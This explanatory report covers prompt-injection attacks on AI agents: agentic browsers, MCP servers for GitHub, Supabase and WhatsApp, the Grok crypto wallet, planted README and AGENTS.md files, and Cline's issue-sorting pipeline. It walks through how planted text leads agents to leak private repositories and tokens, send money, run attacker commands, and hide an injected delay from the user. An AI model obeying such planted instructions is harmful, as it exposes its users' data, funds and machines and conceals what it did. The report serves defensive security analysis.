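The browser makers haven't agreed on whether this behaviour is a flaw. Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to all seven more than 60 days before publication and received thoughtful replies from Brave, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic and Firefox hadn't replied by publication. Perplexity hadn't replied either, according to the paper, but according to the University of Washington's news release, it declined.

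OpenAI's reason would suit an ordinary bug report, where the finder has to show that an attack works, better than it suits this one. The researchers were describing what a browser allows after an injection has succeeded, and OpenAI expects some injections to succeed. According to Fortune (2025), the company had written that Atlas's agent mode "expands the security threat surface".

Zenity had reported end-to-end attacks on Atlas to OpenAI on January 11, 2026, before the Washington tests began. OpenAI acknowledged them on February 17, citing "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments", and said it was actively working on resistance to such attacks. Zenity Labs doesn't blame OpenAI for the lack of a patch. It argues that an agentic browser exists to read content and act on it, so no single line of code can be corrected to fix the problem.

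Anthropic classified Zenity's reports on Claude in Chrome as "informative", according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. Bug-reporting programmes generally use that label for a report that is useful but doesn't call for an immediate fix. SecurityWeek gives no reason for the rating. Anthropic does warn users in the extension, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner quote a warning that begins "HIGH RISK: Claude can take most actions on the internet now". Perhaps the company regards the behaviour as a known risk that users accept when they choose a setting with such a warning, but Zenity's attack also worked in the more cautious mode. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five companies Zenity contacted issued fixes, while others argued that the browsers were working as intended.

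The vendors that Trail of Bits approached declined coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw and the vendor agree on when to publish it. Trail of Bits did not name their products.

The fixes since then are partial. In August 2026, SecurityWeek described the attacks on both Atlas and Claude as unpatched. The same week, Antipov (2026) reported in a Russian news article, *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?*, that OpenAI had confirmed strengthening Atlas after Zenity's report and applying the same measures to the browser features in its ChatGPT app. Both accounts may be right, since stronger screening can make an attack harder without removing the underlying weakness. Antipov doesn't mention anyone repeating the attacks against the strengthened version. Anthropic's own tests of Claude in Chrome found low attack success rates, but they don't show whether Zenity's attacks would still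 work there.

After Zenity got Perplexity's Comet browser to read files on the user's computer, Perplexity added a firm block in code. Zenity bypassed the block twice. Zenity says each fix closed the exact route it had reported but did not change the underlying behaviour.

OpenAI has discontinued Atlas. It announced in July that the browser would stop working on August 9, 2026, days after Zenity's presentation, and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the decision to a cut in side projects. The replacements still offer agentic browsing, so the design question applies to them too.

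### What restrictive and permissive browsers give up

Firefox AI Mode was the most restrictive browser in the Washington study. When the user clicks a button to summarise a page, Firefox writes a prompt containing the text of the outer page, which the user can see. The agent receives nothing else and can't act on the page. An injection could still produce a false summary, but it couldn't send a message or place an order.

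These restrictions make Firefox's agent much less useful. It can't compare two tabs or fill in a form. It even leaves out frames from the same site as the page, which the same-origin policy would let it read, so a summary may omit part of what the user is looking at. Copilot in Edge was unusual in that it could freely read other open tabs but couldn't see frames or act on pages.

Permissive browsers can do the jobs that people want agents for, such as researching a holiday across several sites, booking a restaurant and adding the booking to the calendar. These jobs require the browser to carry information between origins and act in logged-in accounts, and the attacks rely on the same abilities. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner judged that the risks outweighed the benefits, and their paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Their web page for the public, updated in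 April 2026, is a little milder and advises caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome.

Several designs fall in between, and each gives up something different.

Shortly after the Atlas browser launched, Fortune (2025) described its "logged out mode", which let the agent browse without the user's accounts. In this mode, a hijacked agent can't send messages from the user's WhatsApp account, but the agent also can't reply to messages for the user. Trail of Bits suggests a similar separation for agentic browsers in general, with the user logging in again whenever a task requires it. Logging in again takes time, and the agent regains full access to the account for as long as the login lasts.

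Other designs limit which sites an agent can reach. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, including banks. Google's "Agent Origin Sets" are meant to restrict Chrome's agent to origins related to its current task. In Zenity's example, signing up for a newsletter doesn't require WhatsApp, so a well-chosen set would have excluded it and prevented the phishing messages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are related, or whether a malicious page could influence the decision.

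Trail of Bits proposes a rule that doesn't need such a judgment. An agent that has loaded pages from one origin may send requests only to that origin, and an agent that has loaded pages from several may not send any, because nobody can tell which page influenced it. The rule would have stopped both of Zenity's attacks on Atlas. It would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops and buying from the cheaper one, a fairly typical task for a browser agent.

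SOPGuard would allow that purchase if the user approved any transfer it flagged. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that users often miss or ignore security warnings, and that frequent permission requests make them less careful. Confirmation probably works best when it is rare and the screen shows the actual effect, such as the delivery address on an order.

A browser can also restrict specific actions in code, as Atlas did with purchases. That was the only restriction Zenity's researchers failed to bypass, but it covered just one way of buying. A payment permission limited by amount and merchant, and checked by the card issuer, would apply however the agent reached the checkout.

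## API calls: one token, many possible actions

An agent can send a message or spend money without a browser. Most online services have an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that other programs can send them directly. For example, a person closes a bug report on GitHub by clicking a button, but a program can do it by sending GitHub a short message with the report's number and new status. No page loads, so browser protections such as the same-origin policy don't apply.

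### How a request reaches the service

Suppose a developer gives an agent a tool for reading issues, the bug reports and suggestions that people post on a GitHub project. The tool's description includes its name, a short explanation of what it does, and its arguments, such as a repository name. When the model calls the tool, software outside the model turns the call into an API request, attaches a stored access token, and sends the request to GitHub.

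An access token is a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. GitHub, for example, checks that the token is valid and permits the requested action, then performs the action. It can't detect whether the user or a stranger's text prompted the request.

The model often never sees the token, which makes the token harder to steal. But a hijacked agent doesn't have to steal it, because the software attaches it to whatever the model requests.

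### What a token allows

Some tokens are fixed strings, usually called API keys, which a user copies from a service's settings page into the agent's configuration. Others come from OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program sends the user to the service's own login page, which lists the access the program wants. If the user agrees, the service issues a token. An OAuth scope is a named permission attached to that token, such as permission to read a calendar or to edit one, and the service should refuse any request outside it.

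The token's scope can be far broader than the tool's job. Suppose the issue-reading tool's token can also write to every repository in the user's account. GitHub authorizes requests by the token's permissions, whatever the tool is called. The tool's code may be safe if it only sends read requests. Such narrow code makes a harmful change less likely, but the token determines how severe that change can be. A second tool for editing files may well use the same token. If a later version of the first tool can also close issues, that feature will work at once, without a new login. And if the agent can run commands on the computer that stores the token, a hijacked model might find it and bypass the tool altogether.

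A commenter in the forum discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* advises anyone who gives a model a credential to assume "it can do up to whatever that credential is allowed to do". GitHub offers tokens limited to a single repository, as the same commenter points out, but someone has to choose one.

Servers can also keep scopes they no longer need. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents' tools, describes a hypothetical tool server that starts with read-only access to GitHub. It gets write access to support new features, then keeps that access after the developers retire those features. The server becomes more dangerous even though its code, like that of Hardy's compiler, has no bugs.

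### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The client is a component inside the host that manages connections. The MCP server is a separate program that offers tools and carries out calls to them, either on the user's computer or over the internet.

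A remote server often accepts one token from the client and uses another with the service behind it, such as GitHub or Slack. Of the 119 remote servers that Zhou and colleagues could test fully, 81 worked this way. The service receives only the server's token, so it has even less information about who wanted the request. *MCP-38* warns that a server with many users may process a low-privilege user's request with all the permissions the server has accumulated. Such a server would be a confused deputy even without a language model.

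The first version of MCP didn't require remote servers to check who was connecting. A revision in March 2025 made OAuth the standard for logins over the web. Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 live remote servers and found that 41 percent let anyone use their tools without logging in, 29 percent used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30 percent used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 of a company's customer records.

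Better logins would keep strangers from connecting to such servers, but they wouldn't stop prompt injection, because a hijacked agent is already logged in.

### A public issue and the private repositories

The best-known example involves GitHub's official MCP server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers at the security company Invariant Labs describe setting up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. Anyone on GitHub can post an issue on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing instructions. They then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues.

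The agent read the planted issue, went into the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request on the public game's repository. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the account owner's salary and their plan to move to South America.

The request concerned one public repository. But heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works on the user's account, so it could also reach the private ones. The attack was mainly a theft, but the unrequested pull request was also a destructive action. By default, Claude Desktop requires the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

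The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own repositories, and nobody suffered a loss. Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching its server, since the attack doesn't depend on a bug there. It recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also published a rule, for use with its own security product, that stops an agent from touching a second repository in the same session. The rule would have prevented the leak, but the agent could still do damage inside the public repository, for example by closing every issue.

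GitHub (2025) announced in August that it was scanning the server's tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, partly to defend against planted instructions. The scanning protects credentials, which are probably the most valuable thing an attacker could find, but it is unlikely to recognise other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

### A support ticket and the whole database

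A few weeks later, a team called General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack involving Supabase, a company that hosts databases for app developers. Willison (2025) quotes the team's account in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. In the scenario, a developer asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest support tickets. An attacker posing as a customer has filed a ticket containing instructions for the agent. The agent reads it, copies the contents of a private table of access tokens, and adds them to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

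Databases like this one can use row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows each user may see. The attacker couldn't have read the private table directly. The developer only wanted a list of tickets, but the agent connected with a key called `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security, and it could write as well as read.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that no customer has reported a leak of this kind. It also rejects the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, but acknowledges that the server had a higher privilege in this case. The correction about MCP is fair, but it isn't much comfort to a customer, because the security rules, though still in force, didn't apply to the agent.

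The company's first remedies targeted the model. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands they contained, and it experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Read-only mode gives stronger protection. Supabase's documentation already recommended it when Willison wrote about the attack, and he noted that it would have stopped the agent from writing the stolen tokens into the ticket. According to Supabase's current documentation, the server in this mode runs queries as a database user that can't write, and it disables the other tools that make changes. A planted ticket may still lead the model to request a deletion, but the database will reject it, which isn't guaranteed when a tool is only described as read-only.

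In read-only mode, the agent can still read private data, which it might pass on through another tool. Supabase therefore advises developers never to connect agents to production data, meaning the live data of real users. In Supabase's post, the writer admits that he first questioned how General Analysis had set up the server, but then realised that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database and work directly on the live one. Supabase also said it was planning tokens with separate permissions for individual tools and data.

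### When the tool description is the attack

In the GitHub and Supabase attacks, the malicious instructions were in data that the agent looked up. Such instructions can also be in a tool description written by a third party. This helps the attacker because the descriptions of all connected tools are normally in the context before the model makes its first call. The model uses these descriptions to decide how to act, so one tool's description can change how the model uses another tool.

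In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers connected Cursor to two MCP servers. One let the agent read chats and send messages through a WhatsApp account. The other belonged to the researchers and offered a tool that supplied a random fact of the day. That tool's description contained hidden instructions about WhatsApp. When the agent sent a message, the message went to the researchers' number with the user's chat history attached.

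The agent never had to call the fact tool. The two servers didn't communicate, so sandboxing the malicious one wouldn't have helped. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes another attack of this type, in which a tool description leads the model to forward the user's entire conversation to an attacker.

In the WhatsApp test, reading the tool's description before approving it would not have revealed the attack, because the researchers' server first supplied an innocent description and replaced it the second time the server started. Invariant Labs found that some clients showed the description at first but didn't notify the user when it changed. The software recorded that the user had approved the tool, but not which description the user had approved.

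A client could save a tool's approved description and ask for approval again whenever it changes. That would be a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't cover the tool's code or results. The operator of a remote server can change the code without changing the description. The results are new each time and may contain text from strangers, even if the tool's maker is honest.

Invariant Labs' second WhatsApp experiment worked this way. The attacker sent a message to the user's WhatsApp number and needed no malicious server. The agent read the message when it listed recent chats and leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this attack harder and had to adapt the injected text. They suspect that models give less weight to a tool's results than to its description, perhaps because of training like OpenAI's instruction hierarchy.

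Cursor asked the user to confirm each WhatsApp message, but the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and what appeared to be a brief greeting. The stolen text was outside the visible area, so someone in a hurry could easily approve the message. Both experiments were demonstrations. Invariant Labs urged users to be cautious about untrusted servers but reported no subsequent change to Cursor, Claude Desktop or the WhatsApp server.

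### The Grok wallet

A transfer in May 2026 caused a real loss. Bankr lets people trade and send cryptocurrency by writing to its bot on the social network X. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as explaining that every X account that interacts with it automatically gets a wallet, and that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". One of these accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which publicly answers people's posts.

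Grok's wallet contained a lot of money by accident. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that a user asked Grok to name a new cryptocurrency. Bankr created it under the name DebtReliefBot (DRB), and a share of the trading proceeds went to Grok's wallet.

According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it in a public reply, and the decoded text was an instruction to Bankr's bot, which then sent three billion DRB to the attacker. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value of the DRB at $150,000 to $200,000.

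Grok only wrote a reply. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, it had authority over the money through Bankr's bot, which treated a post from the right account as permission to pay. The X account worked like an access token with a very broad scope, and any stranger could try to get Grok to use it. The attacker had widened that scope beforehand by giving the wallet a Bankr membership token, which unlocked more transfer powers.

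Someone deleted the original post, so its exact wording is uncertain. But Bankr attributes the transfer to prompt injection, and the payment is recorded on a public blockchain. Bankr's developer reported that 80 percent of the funds were returned. A group representing DRB holders disputes the company's account and calls the incident theft. It says the attacker offered to return the money only after the community obtained his personal details.

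When DRB first became popular, Bankr's developers guarded against this by making the bot ignore Grok, on the grounds that Grok wasn't designed to manage a wallet. They later rewrote the bot and left the block out. After the theft, they added a stronger block. CryptoSlate reports that they also pointed users to API keys with restricted permissions and a setting that disables commands from X replies.

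Blocking Grok by name is a narrow fix, a little like banning the file name BILL in Hardy's story, because another chatbot with a wallet could make the same mistake. A spending limit is more general. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, an undated help page, lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 per day, and an optional list of permitted recipients. The default limit alone would have stopped this transfer.

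Such a limit also works when there is no attack. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) mentions an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent about 52 million tokens, worth some $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. The loss was larger than Grok's, but reports treated it as an error, so it doesn't belong with the injection cases.

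Errors and misunderstandings may well have caused most real losses so far. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, examined agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. The count depends on what people report, and a victim of prompt injection may not realise there was an attacker.

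Newer models also resist many attacks on wallets. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model on ten wallet tasks each, six of them with planted instructions. Both models ignored a fake invoice and a fake trading pool. Haiku, by its own account, tried to follow two other injections, but a safety filter blocked its tool calls. The test was small, and the models knew they were on a research network, which may have made them more careful.

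Even so, both models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a supposed service for moving funds between blockchains) described in the documentation they were using. The wallet software blocked the payment by checking the recipient against an approved list, outside the model.

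## Repositories and package scripts: text that ends in running code

A wallet or an issue tracker accepts a limited set of requests, so software can check each one against a list. Coding agents can usually run commands in a terminal, which gives them a much broader range of actions. A command's effect depends on the program it starts, which a stranger may have written.

### What an install command runs

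Most software relies on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for reuse. JavaScript developers get most of theirs from npm, a public registry where anyone with an account can publish a package under an unclaimed name. The command `npm install`, followed by a package name, starts several steps:

1. The package manager, a program on the user's computer, looks up the name in the registry and downloads a version of the package, normally the latest.
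2. It reads the package's list of dependencies, meaning the other packages it needs, and downloads those along with their own dependencies. One name can bring in hundreds of packages.
3. If a package comes with an install script, the package manager may run it. Authors use these scripts for ordinary jobs, such as preparing code for a particular type of computer.

A package's install script runs with the privileges of the user who started the installation. Unless a sandbox confines it, the script can read, change or delete that user's files, including any saved access tokens, and connect to the internet.

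Permission to run one install command is therefore permission to run whatever code the package's author has chosen. Each dependency's author has the same power, and can publish a different version tomorrow under the same name. A harness can check the command and the package name, but neither contains the code. The model can't check the code either if it simply runs the command, because the package manager downloads the package and runs its script in one step.

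Some package managers block install scripts until the user approves them. This helps, but the package's main code still runs as soon as the project uses it. Running the project's tests is enough to trigger that code, as Bouras and colleagues observed of pytest.

Developers took this risk long before they had agents, but agents install packages more often and with less scrutiny. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports Bloom Security's finding that agents in the large organisations it studied installed about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and up to about 350 on a developer's machine. These figures exclude dependencies. Bloom works in this field, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

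### Who can write what a coding agent reads

A coding agent reads text from many people in the course of an ordinary job, and some of it is open to almost anyone.

| What the agent reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| README files and other documentation in the repository | The project's maintainers and anyone whose changes they accept |
| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md | The same people, plus any program that can write to the folder |
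| Code comments | The project's contributors and the authors of the packages it uses |
| Issues on a public project | Usually anyone with an account |
| Pull requests on a public project | Usually anyone with an account, before a maintainer has looked at them |
| Test output and error messages | Whoever wrote the tests, the code they test or the packages it uses |
| Online documentation | Whoever runs the website |

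If the user has just downloaded a stranger's repository, the stranger may have written everything in it.

An issue that looks ordinary can be an attack. Researchers at NVIDIA planted one that reported a fault in a library's Windows support and gave a command for reproducing it. A human maintainer would probably have noticed that the library had no Windows support, but an agent might just run the command.

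Harnesses apply stricter checks to some files than to others. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks whether the user trusts a folder before it uses certain configuration files in it, because these can start programs directly. Such files are dangerous even without an agent. Google Cloud describes one that could make a code editor download and run a program when someone opened the project. Its analysts linked the file to a known group of attackers.

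A README doesn't trigger the trust question. The Hacker News (2026) describes a demonstration in which the user asked an agent to test a project's security. The README recommended the project's own checking script, so the agent ran it, and the script started the attacker's program without any warning. Anthropic had patched attacks through configuration files three times in the previous six months, but those patches didn't apply here. Extending the question to README files probably wouldn't help much, because nearly every repository has one and users would soon click through.

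### Mozilla's clean repository

Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which pays researchers for finding weaknesses in AI systems, published a similar demonstration on June 25, 2026. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe asking Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent could run commands as the developer, with access to their files and keys.

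The agent installed the project's requirements, tried to start the program and got an error. The error message included a command for a required setup step. When the agent ran that command, a setup script fetched another command from the internet and ran it, which gave the researchers remote control of the machine. The developer saw only two lines of routine setup messages.

The repository contained a script that fetched the final command from a server and ran it, but never the command itself. Hall and Engelbrecht conclude that no scanner or human reviewer could have found the command in the repository, and that an attacker could replace it at any time without changing the project. They're right about the command, but a careful reviewer should still be suspicious of a script that runs whatever a server sends. Many legitimate installers do the same thing, though, so the script might not stand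 out.

Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection, though it's a borderline case. The user wanted the project set up, and the agent followed the project's setup instructions. A person in a hurry might have done the same and got the same malware. The agent contributed to the outcome because it treated an error message as reliable instructions, and because nobody was monitoring its work.

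The demonstration harmed nobody, and the researchers reported no success rate and no fix by Anthropic. They propose that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script and anything the script downloads. Showing the script seems practical. Showing the downloads is harder, because the server could send something harmless for the preview and something else afterwards. The harness would have to save the downloaded text and run that exact copy.

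### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

In the README and 0DIN demonstrations, the user chose to work on the attacker's project, but the user hadn't chosen any project in a case that the company Forever Security reported on October 22, 2026. Its report, *Markdown Is the New Executable*, describes an agent on a customer's computer that tried to install `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious. The agent was working in the Downloads folder, where it had found an AGENTS.md file disguised as ordinary engineering notes. Part of the file directed it to the package.

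Forever Security blocked the installation before any code ran. Nobody knew where the file had come from. The company showed that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and can set the file's name and contents. It couldn't establish that this had happened to the customer.

David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file by default without asking, though they show a download notification, while Brave asks first. For the attack to work, the user also has to start an agent in the Downloads folder, which people apparently do to tidy it or to work on something they've just downloaded.

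Forever Security then ran the customer's file against Codex on an isolated machine. The file led the agent to change its own settings, and those settings started the installation. The program at the end of the chain ran in more than 90 percent of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute for the real package, which the company ran once. Because Codex uses the same settings everywhere, the change would also have affected later sessions in other folders. This is the kind of lasting internal change that mbgsec worried about in Meta's Rule of Two.

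Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a separate instruction file for it, which made it leak a login token in about half of their tests. The two results aren't directly comparable because the files and goals were different. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that since September, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when it finds no instruction file of its own, so both agents may now load the same planted file.

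It isn't clear what the real package would have done to this customer. David describes it as part of a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted instructions relied on a macOS feature. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for agents, also says that about half of its customers run coding agents in Downloads folders. Nobody outside the company has checked that number.

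By October 26, the npm registry listed only a security placeholder under the package's name, but the agents hadn't changed. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys an AGENTS.md file is working as designed. The design still seems to need improvement. As Forever Security points out, operating systems already block programs from the internet until the user approves them. A harness could do the same with downloaded instruction files, or refuse to load any from the Downloads folder.

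### Documentation that named unclaimed packages

An agent can follow honest instructions and still install an unsafe package. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt that summarizes the site for language models, and software companies use these files to tell coding agents how to install their products. The programmer Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files.

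Researchers at an Israeli startup looked for mistakes in these instructions, and TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported the results on August 30, 2026. The researchers scanned 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500. They found 8,265 llms.txt files, including a longer variant that some sites also publish. On 120 of the sites, one such file referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) reports 227 install commands in those 120 files.

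Some of the names were unclaimed because someone had mistyped them or a company had renamed or abandoned the package. A language model may have invented others while writing the documentation.

The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server whenever a machine ran them. A Fortune 500 company's machine did so within an hour. A few dozen more responses followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the finding that these included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. None of the three developers responded to requests for comment.

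Unlike the 0DIN demonstration, this experiment ran code on machines whose owners had no part in it. The code did no damage, but a criminal could have registered the same names.

These numbers don't show how common the problem is. About 1.5 percent of the files contained an unclaimed name. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 97 percent of the llms.txt files on the sites it tracks received no visits in May 2026, but Claude Code ranked second among the AI tools that did fetch them. Files that document developer tools probably get much more of this traffic than the average file.

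Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, distinguishes the problem from prompt injection. A comment under Schneier's post quotes him as saying that the instruction can be "completely benign", with no malicious person involved when it was written. The danger comes when somebody else claims the name and the agent trusts it without checking who owns it. The distinction holds up because the agent does what the company's documentation recommends and what its user presumably wants, so a filter for planted instructions would find nothing wrong.

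Companies can correct their documentation, and the researchers registered those few names, which kept others from taking them. TechRadar also says agents should stop treating documentation as instructions to execute, but doubts that this will happen soon. A simpler precaution is to refuse any package or version that is only a few days old. Some package managers can already do this, and it would have blocked the researchers' first installation.

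### When compromised software supplies the prompt

An attack in July 2025 had features of both prompt injection and malware. An outsider got a change into the code of Amazon Q Developer, an extension that adds Amazon's coding agent to a popular code editor, and Amazon shipped it in an official release. The change contained a prompt instructing an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a coding error kept the prompt from running and that customers' systems were unharmed. The company withdrew the release, published a clean one and revoked the credentials that had let the attacker in.

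In August, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used set of tools for building software, on npm. An install script in these versions looked for AI agents on the machine, including Claude and Gemini, and prompted them to search for files that might hold passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. The script uploaded stolen data to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. npm removed the malicious versions within hours, but the script had already stolen some developers' credentials.

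The Nx attack doesn't fit the definition of indirect prompt injection well. The malware started the agent and wrote its request, so the agent wasn't reading a stranger's text while working on someone else's request. The agent also wasn't a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because the install script already had all the user's privileges and gained none from the agent. The attackers used the agent as a search tool, and the script could have done a cruder search without it.

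Amazon Q is harder to classify, because a stranger wrote a prompt that the product would have passed to the agent as legitimate. But anyone who can add code to an extension can usually make it delete files directly. Both cases are better described as supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker compromises software on its way to the people who use it. Training a model to distrust web pages and tool results wouldn't have kept the Nx packages off npm. The people who control the releases are best placed to prevent these attacks.

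NVIDIA researchers tested a malicious library that checked whether Codex was running and, if so, created an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and not to mention the delay in its summaries. Although malware planted the text, this counts as prompt injection because the agent was working for a user and obeyed instructions it found along the way.

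According to daily.dev's summary, OpenAI concluded that the risk wasn't much greater than that of any compromised dependency. That's mostly fair, since a malicious library can already do a lot of harm by itself. But the agent wrote the delay into the user's own source code, where it would remain after the developer found and removed the library.

Real attackers have used the same trick of leaving something behind. CoderLegion describes a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that reached developers through an infected npm package. It added commands to the settings of Claude Code and a code editor so it would run again whenever someone opened the project. Deleting the package didn't remove those commands.

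### Agents in build pipelines

The Amazon Q and Nx attackers exploited weaknesses in the projects' build pipelines, the automated jobs that test and publish software, and didn't need an AI agent to get in. GitHub's version, GitHub Actions, can start a job whenever someone proposes a change or posts an issue, or at a fixed time each night.

An agent in such a pipeline is riskier than the same agent on a developer's laptop, mainly because strangers can start it. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a user to open the wrong page, and can try again if the first attempt fails. Usually nobody is watching when the agent runs. The pipeline may also hold the credentials for publishing new versions, so a successful attack could reach everyone who installs the software.

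On December 21, 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a job that used Claude to sort incoming GitHub issues. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that any GitHub user could start the Claude agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run terminal commands. The job put the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness that month, as he describes in *Clinejection* (2026). He tested an injection on his own copy of the project, and it worked every time. He reported the weakness to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company over the next five weeks. Nobody dealt with it, so he published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes.

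On GitHub, the issue-sorting agent could read the project's code and edit issues, but it couldn't change the code or publish a release. However, GitHub let the project's jobs share a cache, a store of files that saves them from downloading the same things repeatedly. The job that published Cline's nightly test versions used files from this cache. Anyone who could run code through the agent could leave altered files there and take over the publishing job, along with its credentials.

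In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent had no permission to publish, but it had the authority to get something published through another program.

Cline's test versions offered little protection either. Khan found that the credentials used to publish them could also publish the versions ordinary users installed, because the extension marketplaces issued credentials for a whole publisher. npm can restrict a credential to one package, but Cline used the same package for test and ordinary releases.

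After Khan's disclosure, Cline began replacing its credentials. On February 10, someone anonymously emailed Khan, claiming to have valid credentials, and he passed this on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old credentials, but it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The company had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one.

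At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change from the previous version was an added install script that installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later. Cline published a clean version after about eight hours and then revoked the right token.

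Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Automated systems also download packages, so this figure doesn't show how many people were affected. But Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) quotes Microsoft as seeing a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

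Cline stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that nobody's data was stolen, but an attacker had installed an agent on other people's computers without their consent and could have installed anything. Cline's editor extensions, which the company says have more than five million installations, were not affected because Cline had correctly replaced their credentials.

The injection weakness and the unauthorised release are both well established, but the link between them is unproven. The attacker very likely got the token through prompt injection. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between January 31 and February 3, possibly using a tool Khan had published himself. He considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but he couldn't confirm it, and Cline's account doesn't identify the attacker or show how they obtained the token.

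Cline now publishes to npm with short-lived credentials that npm gives only to an approved GitHub job. With this method, a token stolen in early February would have been useless by February 17. Short-lived credentials wouldn't help if an attacker took over the publishing job itself, so Cline also stopped using the cache in any job with publishing credentials. The new method has also had a flaw. Adebayo reports that npm identified approved projects by name rather than by a permanent number, which left more than 1,500 packages open to attack until GitHub fixed the problem on October 2, 2026.

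The company removed its issue-sorting agent and says that any replacement will be able to read, but won't be able to run commands. It wrote that letting a model with terminal access process strangers' text in a pipeline is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

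## How often injected instructions succeed

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that produce the attacker's chosen action. Khan's test injection against his own copy of Cline's project worked every time. Atlas followed planted text in about two thirds of runs in the SOPBench tests, and Claude Opus 5 followed it in under 4 percent of attempts in Anthropic's browser tests. The Atlas and Claude tests differed in almost every way that affects the success rate, so their results don't show how much safer one is than the other.

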